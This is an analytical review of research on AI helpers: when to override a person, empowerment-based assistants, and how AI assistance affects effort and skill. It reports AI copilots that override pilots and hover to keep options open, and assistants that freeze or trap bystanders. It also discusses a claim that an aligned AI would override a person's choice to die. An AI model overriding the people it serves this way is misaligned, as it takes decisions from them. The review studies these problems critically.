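In the classic case against paternalism, *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that when the public interferes in someone's private affairs, it will probably do so wrongly, because she knows her circumstances best and cares about them most. This amounts to claiming that 1 − *p* is greater than *q*, which was reasonable for Victorian officials but would be false for a helper that knew her better than she knew herself. Mill also thought that people's own way of living is valuable partly because it is their own, and that argument doesn't depend on who makes fewer mistakes.

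The helper's errors also differ from hers. It has to estimate both *p* and *q*, and may get them wrong. If it thinks it is right 99% of the time but is right only 90% of the time, it will act at once and achieve 8, when asking would have achieved 8.5. It will also be slow to discover this, because it sees her verdict on an action only if it waits for one. If millions of people have the same helper, a preference missing from its model will cause the same mistake for all of them, whereas their own mistakes would mostly have been different.

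The helper can often explain its reasons to her instead of simply obeying or overruling her. Mill allowed that a passer-by may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the man already knows the danger, the passer-by should normally only warn him. A very capable helper should be good at giving warnings. If a clear explanation reduces her error rate from 5% to 1%, asking at *p* = 0.99 is worth 9.8, exactly as much as acting at once. The case for overruling someone is then strongest in an emergency or when the person cannot understand the explanation.

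Overruling an adult is harder to justify when she has understood the warning and still wants to make what the helper considers the worse choice. The helper may know much more than she does about what will happen, but to show that she is making a mistake by her own standards, it also has to show that she cares less about deciding for herself than about what she will lose by making that choice. It may have some evidence of this, for example that she has regretted similar decisions before, but it can give her that evidence and let her decide.

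## Can a helper be built to enlarge the person's capacity to steer?

In an assistance game, the helper acts on its estimate of what the person wants. It could instead try to increase what she is able to do and let her decide how to use that ability. *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a corridor full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, but then it has to know where she is going, and she does nothing. It could also clear a path, which helps her wherever she is going and lets her do the walking.

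To train a helper this way, designers need a number that goes up when the person can do more. Researchers have mostly used empowerment, which is the maximum amount of information that the person's actions could transmit to future states, or an approximation of it that a computer can calculate quickly.

### From game characters to a lunar lander

An early version of the idea came from video games. As Du and colleagues recount, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton proposed in 2016 that a player's artificial companion should combine three aims: the player's empowerment, its own empowerment, and its influence on the player. In 2017, Salge and Polani replaced the companion's influence on the person with the person's influence on the companion. This removes a reason for a robot to push people around and gives it a reason to stay responsive to them. Salge and Polani presented empowerment as a substitute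 for the Three Laws of Robotics, Isaac Asimov's rules for his fictional robots.

Du's team wanted to find out whether such a helper would help real people. They began with a simulated person on a grid, who was heading for a goal square but needed an assistant to move the blocks in her way. When the assistant had to infer her goal from only two candidates, one of them correct, she always reached it. When she started in the centre with blocks on all four sides and the assistant treated every square as a possible goal, she reached it only half the time. The assistant sometimes put a block on her real goal. She then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no evidence of its mistake.

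An assistant that maximised the number of different positions she and the blocks could end up in never had this problem. She always reached her goal, but from the centre she took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when the assistant could infer her goal accurately. Du and colleagues conclude that inferring the goal works better when the possible goals are few and correctly listed.

The study with people used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Calculating true empowerment takes too long during a game, so the study used a proxy. From each state, the software simulated ten random sequences of controls and measured the variance of the craft's final positions, with higher variance counting as more control. The paper acknowledges that this proxy assumes chance affects every state equally. If one part of the sky were gusty, the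 wind would spread out the final positions and raise the score there, even though the pilot had no control over the wind.

Twenty participants each played 50 games with each of two automatic copilots, which could override their controls but couldn't see the landing site. Training rewarded both copilots when the craft landed at the site, and also gave one of them a small bonus based on the proxy. Participants landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus copilot and 17% with the other, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

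Participants also said that the bonus copilot made parts of the task easier. It is less clear whether they felt more in control. They rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus copilot and 3.6 with the other, but this difference was not statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of questions. Although participants gained control over where the craft came down, their comments suggest that they lost some control over the sideways thrusters as the bonus copilot steadied the craft.

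When Du's team made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. Landing rules out all the other places the craft could have gone, so a copilot rewarded mostly for keeping them open has an incentive to prevent landing. The study supports adding a small empowerment bonus to a reward for the task itself, but it doesn't show that empowerment can replace that reward.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* criticises this approach because it is hard to extend to complicated environments, and because a wide spread of final states needn't include the ones the person wants. It instead trains the assistant to increase effective empowerment, which depends on what people actually do. A neural network estimates this by learning to distinguish states that followed a person's action from states drawn from elsewhere. If knowing the action makes this much easier, the action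 carried a lot of information about the future. The assistant learns to bring about situations in which the person's actions carry more of this information. This method outperformed earlier ones on harder versions of the block-moving grid and worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

### An assistant that stops typing

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. Such an assistant often suggests a large block of code that rests on a wrong assumption, and the programmer who accepts it then has to find and fix the mistake. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable text and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

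The training examples come from finished programs. The software cuts a program at a random point, and a language model estimates the probability of each later token (a short piece of text), given everything before it. The software multiplies these probabilities in order and discards the rest of the program once the product falls below a threshold. The assistant learns to produce only the text between the cut and the discarded part.

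Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.3. The running products are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.27. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

The justification uses the entropy of the next token, which is the uncertainty about what the programmer will write:

*I*(next token; later text) = *H*(next token) − *H*(next token | later text) ≤ *H*(next token)

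The left-hand side is the effective empowerment of writing that token. It can't exceed the entropy, because the subtracted term is never negative. If the next token is nearly certain, writing it can carry almost no information into the rest of the program, so the programmer loses little influence when the assistant writes it for her. The method estimates the entropy very roughly, from the probability the language model gave to the one token that actually came next.

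However, a choice can have high entropy without mattering. It is hard to predict whether a programmer will call a variable "total" or "result". The name reappears whenever she uses the variable, so her choice carries information, but the program does the same thing either way.

A larger problem arises if the assistant becomes much better at prediction. In the experiments, the model that estimated the probabilities saw only the code so far, not the problem it was meant to solve, so it could be confident mainly about routine text. A model that knew the problem and the programmer well could predict far more of her decisions, and the same rule would then train the assistant to make them for her. The method leaves her the decisions the model can't predict, just as human helpers leave people the decisions they can't predict. Designers can preserve some of these decisions for her by withholding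 information from the model, as Ellis and colleagues did, but her share then depends on how much they withhold.

#### Eighteen programmers

Ellis and colleagues tested the assistant on 18 people. Each person worked on one of two programming problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The order of the assistants was random. One assistant was a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained with Empower. The other, the baseline, was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

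| | Empower | Untrained baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference for Empower was statistically significant (p = 0.015). Empower made 38% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 31% higher in relative terms, although people still rejected more than nine suggestions in ten. They rated its suggestions more relevant 61% of the time, but this could easily have been chance.

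These results are better evidence about convenience than about agency. Everyone was trying to pass fixed tests on a set problem, so nobody could use the assistant to pursue a goal of their own. The paper doesn't report whether either assistant helped people solve the problem. People may have deleted less with Empower because it made fewer decisions they had to reverse, but its suggestions were also much shorter. The amount they deleted was about 22% of the average suggestion's length with Empower and 16% with the baseline, though accepted suggestions may not have been of average length. People might have been just as pleased with an ordinary assistant trained to write less.

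A better test of agency would be to give several people the same starting code, ask each to write a different program, and count how often they end up with the program they intended.

#### Simulated programmers

The team also ran a larger test on 554 competition problems, with a language model in place of the programmer. The simulated programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion, then wrote up to ten tokens itself. With Gemma 3 as the programmer and Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of problems when the assistant was trained with Empower. They solved 7.0% with the best alternative, which trained the assistant to copy the next 20 tokens of sample programs.

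According to the paper's original abstract, Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline of this kind. The paper's tables don't support that average. Across three assistants and two simulated programmers, the increases over the 20-token baseline range from 31% to 191%, with a mean of about 107%. The advantage over the best alternative was sometimes small. In one pairing, Empower had a success rate of 21.8%, compared with 19.8% for an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens, a difference within the margin of error. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version keeps the preference and acceptance results but omits the 192% figure.

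Even the large gains are differences between assistants. The tables don't show how many problems the simulated programmer could solve alone, so we can't tell how much any assistant added to its abilities. A language model also wrote the sample programs used for training. The method needs only a collection of human writing, but tests on programs that people wrote are needed to show whether it would find the points where people make important decisions.

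### When help for one person costs another

If a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, she has more options but her colleagues have fewer. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) raises the same worry about care, where an assistant for one person often works among family members and other carers.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in 400 randomly generated layouts of a 5×5 grid. Each layout contained an assistant, the user it was helping, and a bystander. The user and the bystander were simulated people with their own goals, and boxes and walls could block their way. The team estimated how much information the bystander's actions carried into the next three steps and added this up over an episode. They counted the assistant as having disempowered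 the bystander if the total was lower than it would have been had the assistant acted at random.

The table shows how often this happened for assistants with different abilities. One set of assistants maximised the user's empowerment, while the other pursued the user's inferred goal.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
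| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants had a reason to harm the bystander. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing him would have done nothing for the user. Some assistants that could freeze the bystander did so whenever he moved near the user.

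The percentages count any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small, so they measure how often bystanders lost influence but not how much. Trained assistants are also compared with a random assistant, which will presumably freeze the bystander fairly often if it can, and this makes it easier for a trained assistant to look harmless. But this can't explain the gap between 27% and 96%, because both kinds of trained assistant are compared with the same baseline. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing a single inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference. The assistant that maximises empowerment calculates the user's options by assuming the bystander moves at random, so it gains less from stopping him.

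As a remedy, the team trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, and tested it on 110 other layouts. An assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user reached her goals significantly less often. The assistant also has to know what actions each bystander can take, and someone has to decide how much weight each person gets. Equal weights may be right in a shared kitchen, but a patient might reasonably expect her own medical robot to put her first.

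### Is empowerment nearly enough?

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that a very capable AI would not need a detailed model of human values. Knowledge, health, wealth and influence help people get whatever they want in the long run, so the best plans for very different goals begin in much the same way. Cannell expresses this as a limit in which the best plan for empowerment approaches the best plan for the person's actual goal as the planner discounts the future less. An AI that pursued empowerment would also avoid locking in a mistaken account of values that are likely to change anyway.

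He adds that a selfish AI would need a good way to estimate its own empowerment. An altruistic AI could apply the same method to other people, so most technical obstacles to building an altruistic AI would also be obstacles to building a selfish one.

Cannell thinks a practical measure of empowerment should count only what a person could realistically work out how to do. The standard formula counts every possible sequence of actions. Anyone could gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency today by typing the right sequence of keystrokes, so the formula would treat everyone as if they already had that money.

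His main experimental support is a study by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques. In a small grid world, their assistant opened a door for another agent and got out of its way without knowing the agent's goal. But when the assistant planned only a short way ahead, it blocked the agent from entering a tunnel that led to a large reward, because there were few options inside the tunnel.

#### Options that people want to use up

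Commenters on the essay point out that people often want to give up options, as when tourists board a submarine or protesters have themselves tied to a tree. One commenter, Charlie Steiner, objects that an AI whose only goal was for him to be powerful would oppose his using that power, since he might use it up.

Cannell concedes that empowerment always favours saving money over buying an expensive meal, so he would use learned human values for short-term pleasures and empowerment for the long term. But he doesn't think the hovering lander counts against him, because a copilot that planned further ahead would account for the fuel running out and land. The commenter who raised the example replies that this only moves the difficulty to choosing the time horizon, since a helper with too short a horizon hovers and one with too long a horizon never lets anyone spend their money.

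People give up many options for reasons other than short-term pleasure. Someone who has a child or joins a religious order gives up other ways of living for decades, and may regard this as the best thing she ever did. A helper that combined Cannell's two aims could still try to talk her out of it, because the sacrifice is long and does not empower her. His argument is more convincing for the early part of a plan, when almost any goal requires resources, but the helper could not use it to judge when she should stop collecting them.

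The hardest case in the discussion is a person who decides, after living well for centuries, that she wants to die. Cannell replies that a fully aligned AI would prevent suicide, because the wish to die comes from suffering and most people would rather have the suffering removed. Another commenter notes that several countries permit euthanasia. Whoever is right, a helper that refuses her overrides her present choice to protect her future options.

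#### Misuse and irrelevance

Having more options is not always safe. One commenter observes that a person might want to limit her own power because she knows it would corrupt her, or so that she can't destroy the sun with a typo. A simple measure of empowerment counts both safeguards as losses. People can also use their options against each other. Cannell suggests empowering humanity as a whole, but leaves open how to add up the empowerment of different people. Even with two simulated people on a grid, Yang's team found no way to do this without some loss to the user.

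The same commenter imagines a box that encrypts a person's actions and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. The box would satisfy a helper that counts only distinguishable results, as would the unexplained remote control to the universe and the board of useless switches. Cannell's restriction to what a person could realistically work out would help with the box, because nobody could work out which action leads to the future she wants. It would not help with the switches, because they are easy to understand but have nothing to do with her goals.

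#### Power that somebody else hands over

A sympathetic commenter says he enjoys power far more when he has earned it than when it is given to him. He compares it to a video game, in which barely surviving an extremely hard challenge is more satisfying than using a free item that makes the player invincible. The invincible player can reach more of the game, so a helper built to empower the player would hand out the item at the start.

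This is a stronger reason to let people refuse help than to withhold it from people who want it. Someone who needs clean water gains nothing from the challenge of finding it. But a helper can spoil a challenge even for someone it doesn't help. A climber can ignore a mountain's cable car, but she can no longer be the only one who has seen the view.

### Rewarding goals that the person could attain

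Some of these problems arise because empowerment counts distinguishable futures whether or not anyone would want them. An alternative objective is Heitzig and Potham's individual power, which measures how reliably a person could attain each of many possible goals. A helper with this objective gains nothing from useless switches or an encrypting box.

A helper built to increase a person's individual power has a reason to explain things, because clear instructions or a less confusing menu would raise that power. They would not raise her empowerment, a measure that already assumes she makes the best use of her actions.

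The lander example shows how the incentives change. Suppose there are four landing sites, and a pilot with a good copilot can reach whichever one she chooses 80% of the time. With an exponent of 2, her individual power is log₂(4 × 0.8²), or about 1.4 bits. A copilot that always hovers reduces her chance of reaching each site to zero, which gives the worst possible score.

Goals can also include how a person achieves something. If "reach the summit without help" is one of the goals, a helper that carries the climber to the top has made it unattainable. But the designers have to think of including such a goal. Malicious goals are also a problem, because the ability to ruin a neighbour counts as power unless the designers exclude it or give enough weight to the neighbour's loss. The simulations by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested only how often the two measures agree, so they don't show how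 a helper trained on either one would behave.

The change of measure also doesn't fully remove the incentive to hoard options. Before the pilot lands, she can reach four sites and her score is 1.4 bits. After she lands, she has attained one goal and can't attain the others, so her score is 0. A copilot rewarded with her score at every moment would gain by keeping her in the air a little longer, although the measure's penalty for delay works against this. If the designers instead measured her power only once, before she chose a site, the copilot would do best by taking her promptly to whichever one she picked. That works for a single flight, but a whole life has no single moment of choice, and a helper that considered only her power at the start would have no reason to keep other goals within her reach in case she changed her mind.

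## Does reliable help weaken the person who receives it?

A helper can let a person do more with its help but leave her able to do less without it. She may try less hard because she trusts the helper to make up the difference. She may also lose a skill, or never learn it, because the helper does the tasks that would have given her practice. Effort can return as soon as she has a reason to try, but a skill takes time to rebuild. Both losses can occur even when her work still affects the outcome, unlike in the example of the $250 gift, where the helper determined it.

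### Trying less

After a stroke, some patients retrain a weak arm with a robot that helps them complete each movement. *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation* (Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues, 2008) reports that patients pushed less when the robot supplied enough force to finish the movement for them, which the researchers called "slacking". The patients' arms were no weaker than before, so the change was in their effort.

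An older trial suggests that the effect can outlast the help. In *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients*, Avorn and Langer (1982) randomly divided 72 residents into three groups. An examiner helped the first group put together a simple jigsaw puzzle, gave the second group only encouragement, and held no practice sessions with the third. Afterwards, the helped residents did worse on the puzzle than they had at the start, while the encouraged residents improved. Lower confidence or effort seems a more likely cause of the decline than lack of practice, which could explain why the helped residents didn't improve but doesn't explain well why they got worse within a few sessions.

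Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to measure effort separately by letting people skip problems. In their first experiment, online participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants had an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. The assisted group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the control group, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

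Part of this gap may have come from the team's exclusion rule. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by asking the assistant. A second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, used an unaided pretest instead. The gap in correct answers shrank but was still statistically significant (71% against 77%; d = −0.20, or a fifth of a standard deviation). The gap in skipping also shrank (10% against 7%) and could easily be due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, showed the same general pattern. The evidence that people performed worse is stronger than the evidence that they gave up more often.

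Skipping is also an imperfect measure of effort, because someone who has learned less from the first problems is less likely to solve the next one. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so people had little reason to persist, and someone filling in her own tax return might try harder.

How people used the assistant seemed to affect how well they later solved problems alone. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had the assistant said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not have caused the difference. The 37 people who reported not using it at all solved 89%, well above the control group, though neither group used AI. The pretest showed no significant difference between these groups, so it probably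 failed to measure some trait of people who choose to work alone.

### Skills that people never learn

The best-known trial of AI and learning took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms and had four 90-minute mathematics sessions (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared students who practised alone with students who had ordinary ChatGPT and students who had a tutoring version that gave hints but withheld answers.

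KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than students who practised alone, but scored 17% lower on the test. Those with the tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as students who practised alone. The students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

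The widely cited 17% loss is uncertain. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data from 44 classrooms. The original trial had assigned whole classrooms to each kind of help, so the effective sample was far smaller than the number of students. After correcting for this, the reanalysis estimated a loss of 5.4 percentage points of the maximum score, with a plausible range from a loss of 12.4 points to a gain of 1.5. The gains during practice remained clear. The trial therefore shows that students can do much better with AI without learning more, but it leaves open whether ordinary ChatGPT reduced their learning. Students also took the test minutes after practising, so the results are weak evidence of what they remembered a month later.

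In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two tasks that required an unfamiliar software library, and let half of them use an AI assistant. All then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average (d = 0.74) and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. The largest gap was in debugging, which means finding out why code fails. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which was probably useful practice.

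Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
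| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people sorted themselves into them, but the first and last rows make an interesting comparison. Both kinds of user had the assistant write the code, and they differed in whether they asked a few questions afterwards.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a trial of about the same size that followed people for slightly longer. Its 55 students wrote code with or without AI and then tried to recall a line of it. Two days later, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. But the recall test didn't measure programming ability, and people rarely try to memorise text they didn't write.

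Other evidence suggests that help can improve what a person later does alone. In the randomised trial in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had access to AI while studying did better on a test without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of such trials, reports the gain as 0.27 standard deviations among 211 people. The gain was concentrated among those who used AI to explain concepts, and those who used it to generate text did not keep their gains once the AI was removed. However, students with access were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores.

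These results are compatible if AI can either replace practice or improve it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, draws this distinction. Two programmers can submit equally good work with AI even though only one has learned to do the work. The findings are consistent with the idea that when supervised contests ban AI, they admit programmers who practised with it and exclude those who used it instead of practising. The study is observational, but it explains why a record of successful assisted work is weak evidence of skill.

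### Skills that people already have

The most direct evidence of people losing a skill, rather than failing to learn one, comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined procedures done without AI at Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced AI assistance. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) notes that the 19 endoscopists were experienced.

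The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain the result. Even if AI was the cause, the result doesn't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were paying less attention because they were used to AI pointing things out. Researchers could distinguish the two by telling doctors that a certain set of procedures would be checked closely. If detection recovered at once, the doctors had been paying less attention, and if it recovered only after weeks of practice, they had lost skill.

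A fall in performance when a tool is taken away doesn't by itself show that using the tool did harm, because, as Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out, the person may just be missing its help. An accountant who works more slowly without a spreadsheet may be no worse at arithmetic than she ever was. To tell whether the tool weakened her, we would need to compare her unaided work with what she could have done if she had never had it. The colonoscopy study comes close to this, because it compares unaided work before and after the tool was introduced.

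### A model of skill and delegation

Experiments that last an hour or a few months can't show what happens over a working life. Park, Kim and Han try to extrapolate with a pair of equations. Let *H* be a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and *D* the share of tasks she hands to an AI. Her skill changes at the rate

*dH*/*dt* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The first term is learning, which happens only on the share of tasks she does herself, slows down as she nears mastery, and builds on the skill she already has. The small number *ε* (epsilon), set to 0.01, lets her learn even if she starts with no skill. The second term is forgetting, which is faster when she delegates more. The constants *α* and *β* set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

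Suppose she always delegates the same share, *α* equals *β*, and *ε* is small enough to ignore. Her skill stops changing when learning and forgetting balance:

(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) = *D*, so *H* = (1 − 2*D*)/(1 − *D*)

If she delegates 30% of her tasks, her skill settles at about 0.57. If she delegates half, it falls to zero.

Strangely, this result implies that a pianist who goes from playing every day to every other day would eventually be unable to play at all. It follows from the assumption that at low skill, learning and forgetting are both proportional to the skill that remains, so whichever is faster stays faster as skill declines.

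*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) also assumes that practice builds skill and disuse erodes it, but in its model forgetting weakens faster than learning as skill falls. Unless the person delegates everything, the two therefore balance at a skill level above zero, given by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*), where *p* is the share delegated and Δ is the strength of forgetting. The table compares the models when learning and forgetting are equally strong.

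| Share delegated | Park and colleagues, ignoring *ε* | Park and colleagues, *ε* = 0.01 | Huang and Vishnoi, Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The models make nearly the same predictions about light delegation but completely different ones about heavy delegation. The trials described above can't show which model is right, because they measured unaided skill only once or twice after the help.

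#### When reliance follows results

In both models, people delegate more when the AI does better than they do. Delegating reduces their practice, which makes the AI look even better by comparison. Park and colleagues add social pressure, so people also delegate more when others do.

With this feedback, Huang and Vishnoi's model has two resting points instead of one. A person ends up either with full skill and no delegation or with no skill and complete delegation, depending on where she starts. Suppose the AI's skill and hers are both 0.5 and Δ is 2. The dividing line is then at one third of tasks delegated, so she ends up fully skilled if she starts by delegating 30% of her tasks but with no skill if she starts at 40%. For someone matched with an AI of skill 0.8, the line is at about 11%. A better AI therefore makes it easier to become dependent, and her results improve for longer before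 they get worse.

The people in this model consider only current results, not how delegation will affect them later. Someone who knew about the risk could decide to keep practising. Huang and Vishnoi say their model describes the general shape of the process and isn't calibrated to human behaviour.

#### Is the loss irreversible?

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their equation does not generally support this. If a person with no skill stops delegating, *D* is zero and the equation can be solved exactly. With *ε* at 0.01, her skill reaches 0.5 after about 4.6/*α* units of time and 0.9 after about 6.7/*α*. The paper gives the timescale as roughly 1/(*αε*), or 100/*α*, which is how long recovery would take if she kept learning at her initial pace. But in this model she learns faster as soon as she has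 some skill to build on.

Suppose ten years of complete delegation reduce her skill from 1 to 0.01, which makes *β* about 0.46 a year. If *α* is the same, her skill returns to 0.9 in about 13 years. For recovery to take two centuries, *α* would have to be about a fifteenth of *β*. But Park's team estimates both only once, using school mathematics scores from 15 countries, and there *α* is about three times *β*. In their test of how *ε* affects recovery, recovery takes 77.8 units of time when *ε* is 0.01 and 28.0 when *ε* is 0.25.

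Relearning may be faster than any of these figures, because the equation treats an expert who is out of practice like a beginner. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that people relearn faster than they first learned, which psychologists have known since the nineteenth century.

The trap in the model comes from how people delegate. Once their skill is near zero and the AI is better, they keep delegating and never practise. The loss of skill lasts only as long as they keep doing this.

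Data support only a small part of the model. Park and colleagues estimated the rate of forgetting in each of four fields from a single figure, such as the fall in adenoma detection, and a model of gradual decline could have matched those figures equally well. For aviation, they took a study's finding that 38% of pilots failed certain tasks to mean that average skill had fallen by 38%. Their best-known prediction is that skill collapses once AI reaches about 85% of human ability. This threshold comes from simulations with random variation between people. In the equations themselves, full skill without delegation remains stable as long as AI is below 100% of human ability. They acknowledge that current evidence supports the rates of forgetting but not the threshold or the two separate outcomes, which they regard as hypotheses.

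### Offloading that does no harm

The worry is at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that people who rely on writing will become forgetful. Perhaps they did lose some ability to memorise speeches, but few would give up writing to get it back. People have since relied on calculators for arithmetic without losing the ability to run their lives.

Margondai and colleagues consider this objection and give three reasons why AI may differ from a calculator. A calculator replaces one limited function, while AI can replace judgement. Companies often design AI products to keep people using them. AI can also adapt to a person's habits. The point about companies doesn't apply to a well-meaning helper, and adaptation could benefit the person, since a helper with information about her abilities can better choose which tasks to leave to her. The remaining concern is the breadth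 of what AI can replace.

The helper's breadth matters because people who give up one skill usually benefit by getting better at another. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, observes that people who delegate tasks can get less practice at doing them but become better at supervising them. In a model by Park's team, a person with two skills delegated one and spent the time on the other, and her combined skill rose modestly. When the AI could do both, she lost both skills, but this result again assumes that people delegate whatever the AI does better. Many people still play chess, for example, although computers have beaten the best players for decades.

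Help can also be worth some loss of skill. Heydari describes a trial of breast-cancer screening in which AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44.3% while they found cancer at a similar rate. If the radiologists slowly get worse at reading scans alone, their patients may be no worse off as long as the AI keeps working. The trial doesn't show whether the radiologists lose this skill.

### Which skills does steering require?

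To keep directing her own life, a person needs to be able to set her aims and judge whether the results serve them. Sometimes she also needs to be able to take over from her helper, but she doesn't need every skill the helper has.

Setting a goal requires less technical skill than achieving it. Amina doesn't need to know how to calculate the interest on a loan to decide that she would rather have a bakery than retire early. But she does need to know roughly what running a bakery is like and what she would give up for it, and people often learn such things by doing some of the work. The trials of AI did not test whether delegation weakens people's ability to set goals, because the researchers chose the task for everyone.

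Some results are easy to judge without the skill that produced them, and others are hard. Anyone can tell whether a meal tastes good, but a pension plan may look fine for thirty years and then fail, when it is too late to choose another. Where results come late or are hard to see, the person has to judge the work itself, which usually takes some of the skill needed to do it. This is why the gap in debugging that Shen and Tamkin found is worrying. A programmer who no longer writes code may not miss the ability to write it, but she does need to notice when the AI's code is wrong.

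A person can also pick up her helper's mistakes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss a study by Vicente and others in which an AI gave good advice on most medical training cases but was always wrong about one type. Later, without the AI, trainees who had received its advice got 26% of that type wrong, while those who had trained without it got 1% wrong. On other cases, the trainees who had received advice did slightly better. A test of average accuracy could therefore miss that they had become less able to correct the AI on the cases it got wrong.

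A person's ability to take over from her helper matters when the help might stop suddenly or she might want to dismiss the helper. If she has time, she can relearn a skill or hire someone who has it. Margondai and colleagues point out that an emergency doesn't give her that time, so a pilot whose autopilot fails must already have the skill. Pilot research cited by Park's team suggests that such skills don't all fade equally. Pilots kept most of their manual flying skill, but many failed tasks that required keeping track of the aircraft's situation, which automation normally did for them.

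Not everyone needs to be able to do every task without the helper. A town can manage with a few people who know how to run the waterworks by hand. But it also matters who keeps the skill, because if only the helper's owner employs such people, everyone else depends on that owner.

### Help that fades

Designers of rehabilitation robots have dealt with slacking by making the robot reduce its help whenever the patient is doing well. A simple version of this "assist-as-needed" controller sets the force for the next movement as follows:

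next force = *f* × current force + *g* × error

The error is how far the patient fell short of the intended movement, and *g* determines how strongly the robot responds to it. The forgetting factor, *f*, is slightly below 1. If it were 1, the robot would increase its force until the error disappeared and then keep pushing just as hard, leaving the patient nothing to do. If *f* is 0.9, the force falls by a tenth after each accurate movement, and after seven it is less than half what it was. The patient then has to do more to keep the movement accurate. If she can't, the error grows and the robot helps more.

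This fading is a drawback for someone who will always need help. The force stays constant only when it equals *g* × error/(1 − *f*). Suppose *f* is 0.9, *g* is 5 newtons per centimetre, and the patient needs 10 newtons to move her arm. The robot will keep supplying that force only if she keeps falling short by 0.2 centimetres. If its help faded faster, she would fall short by more.

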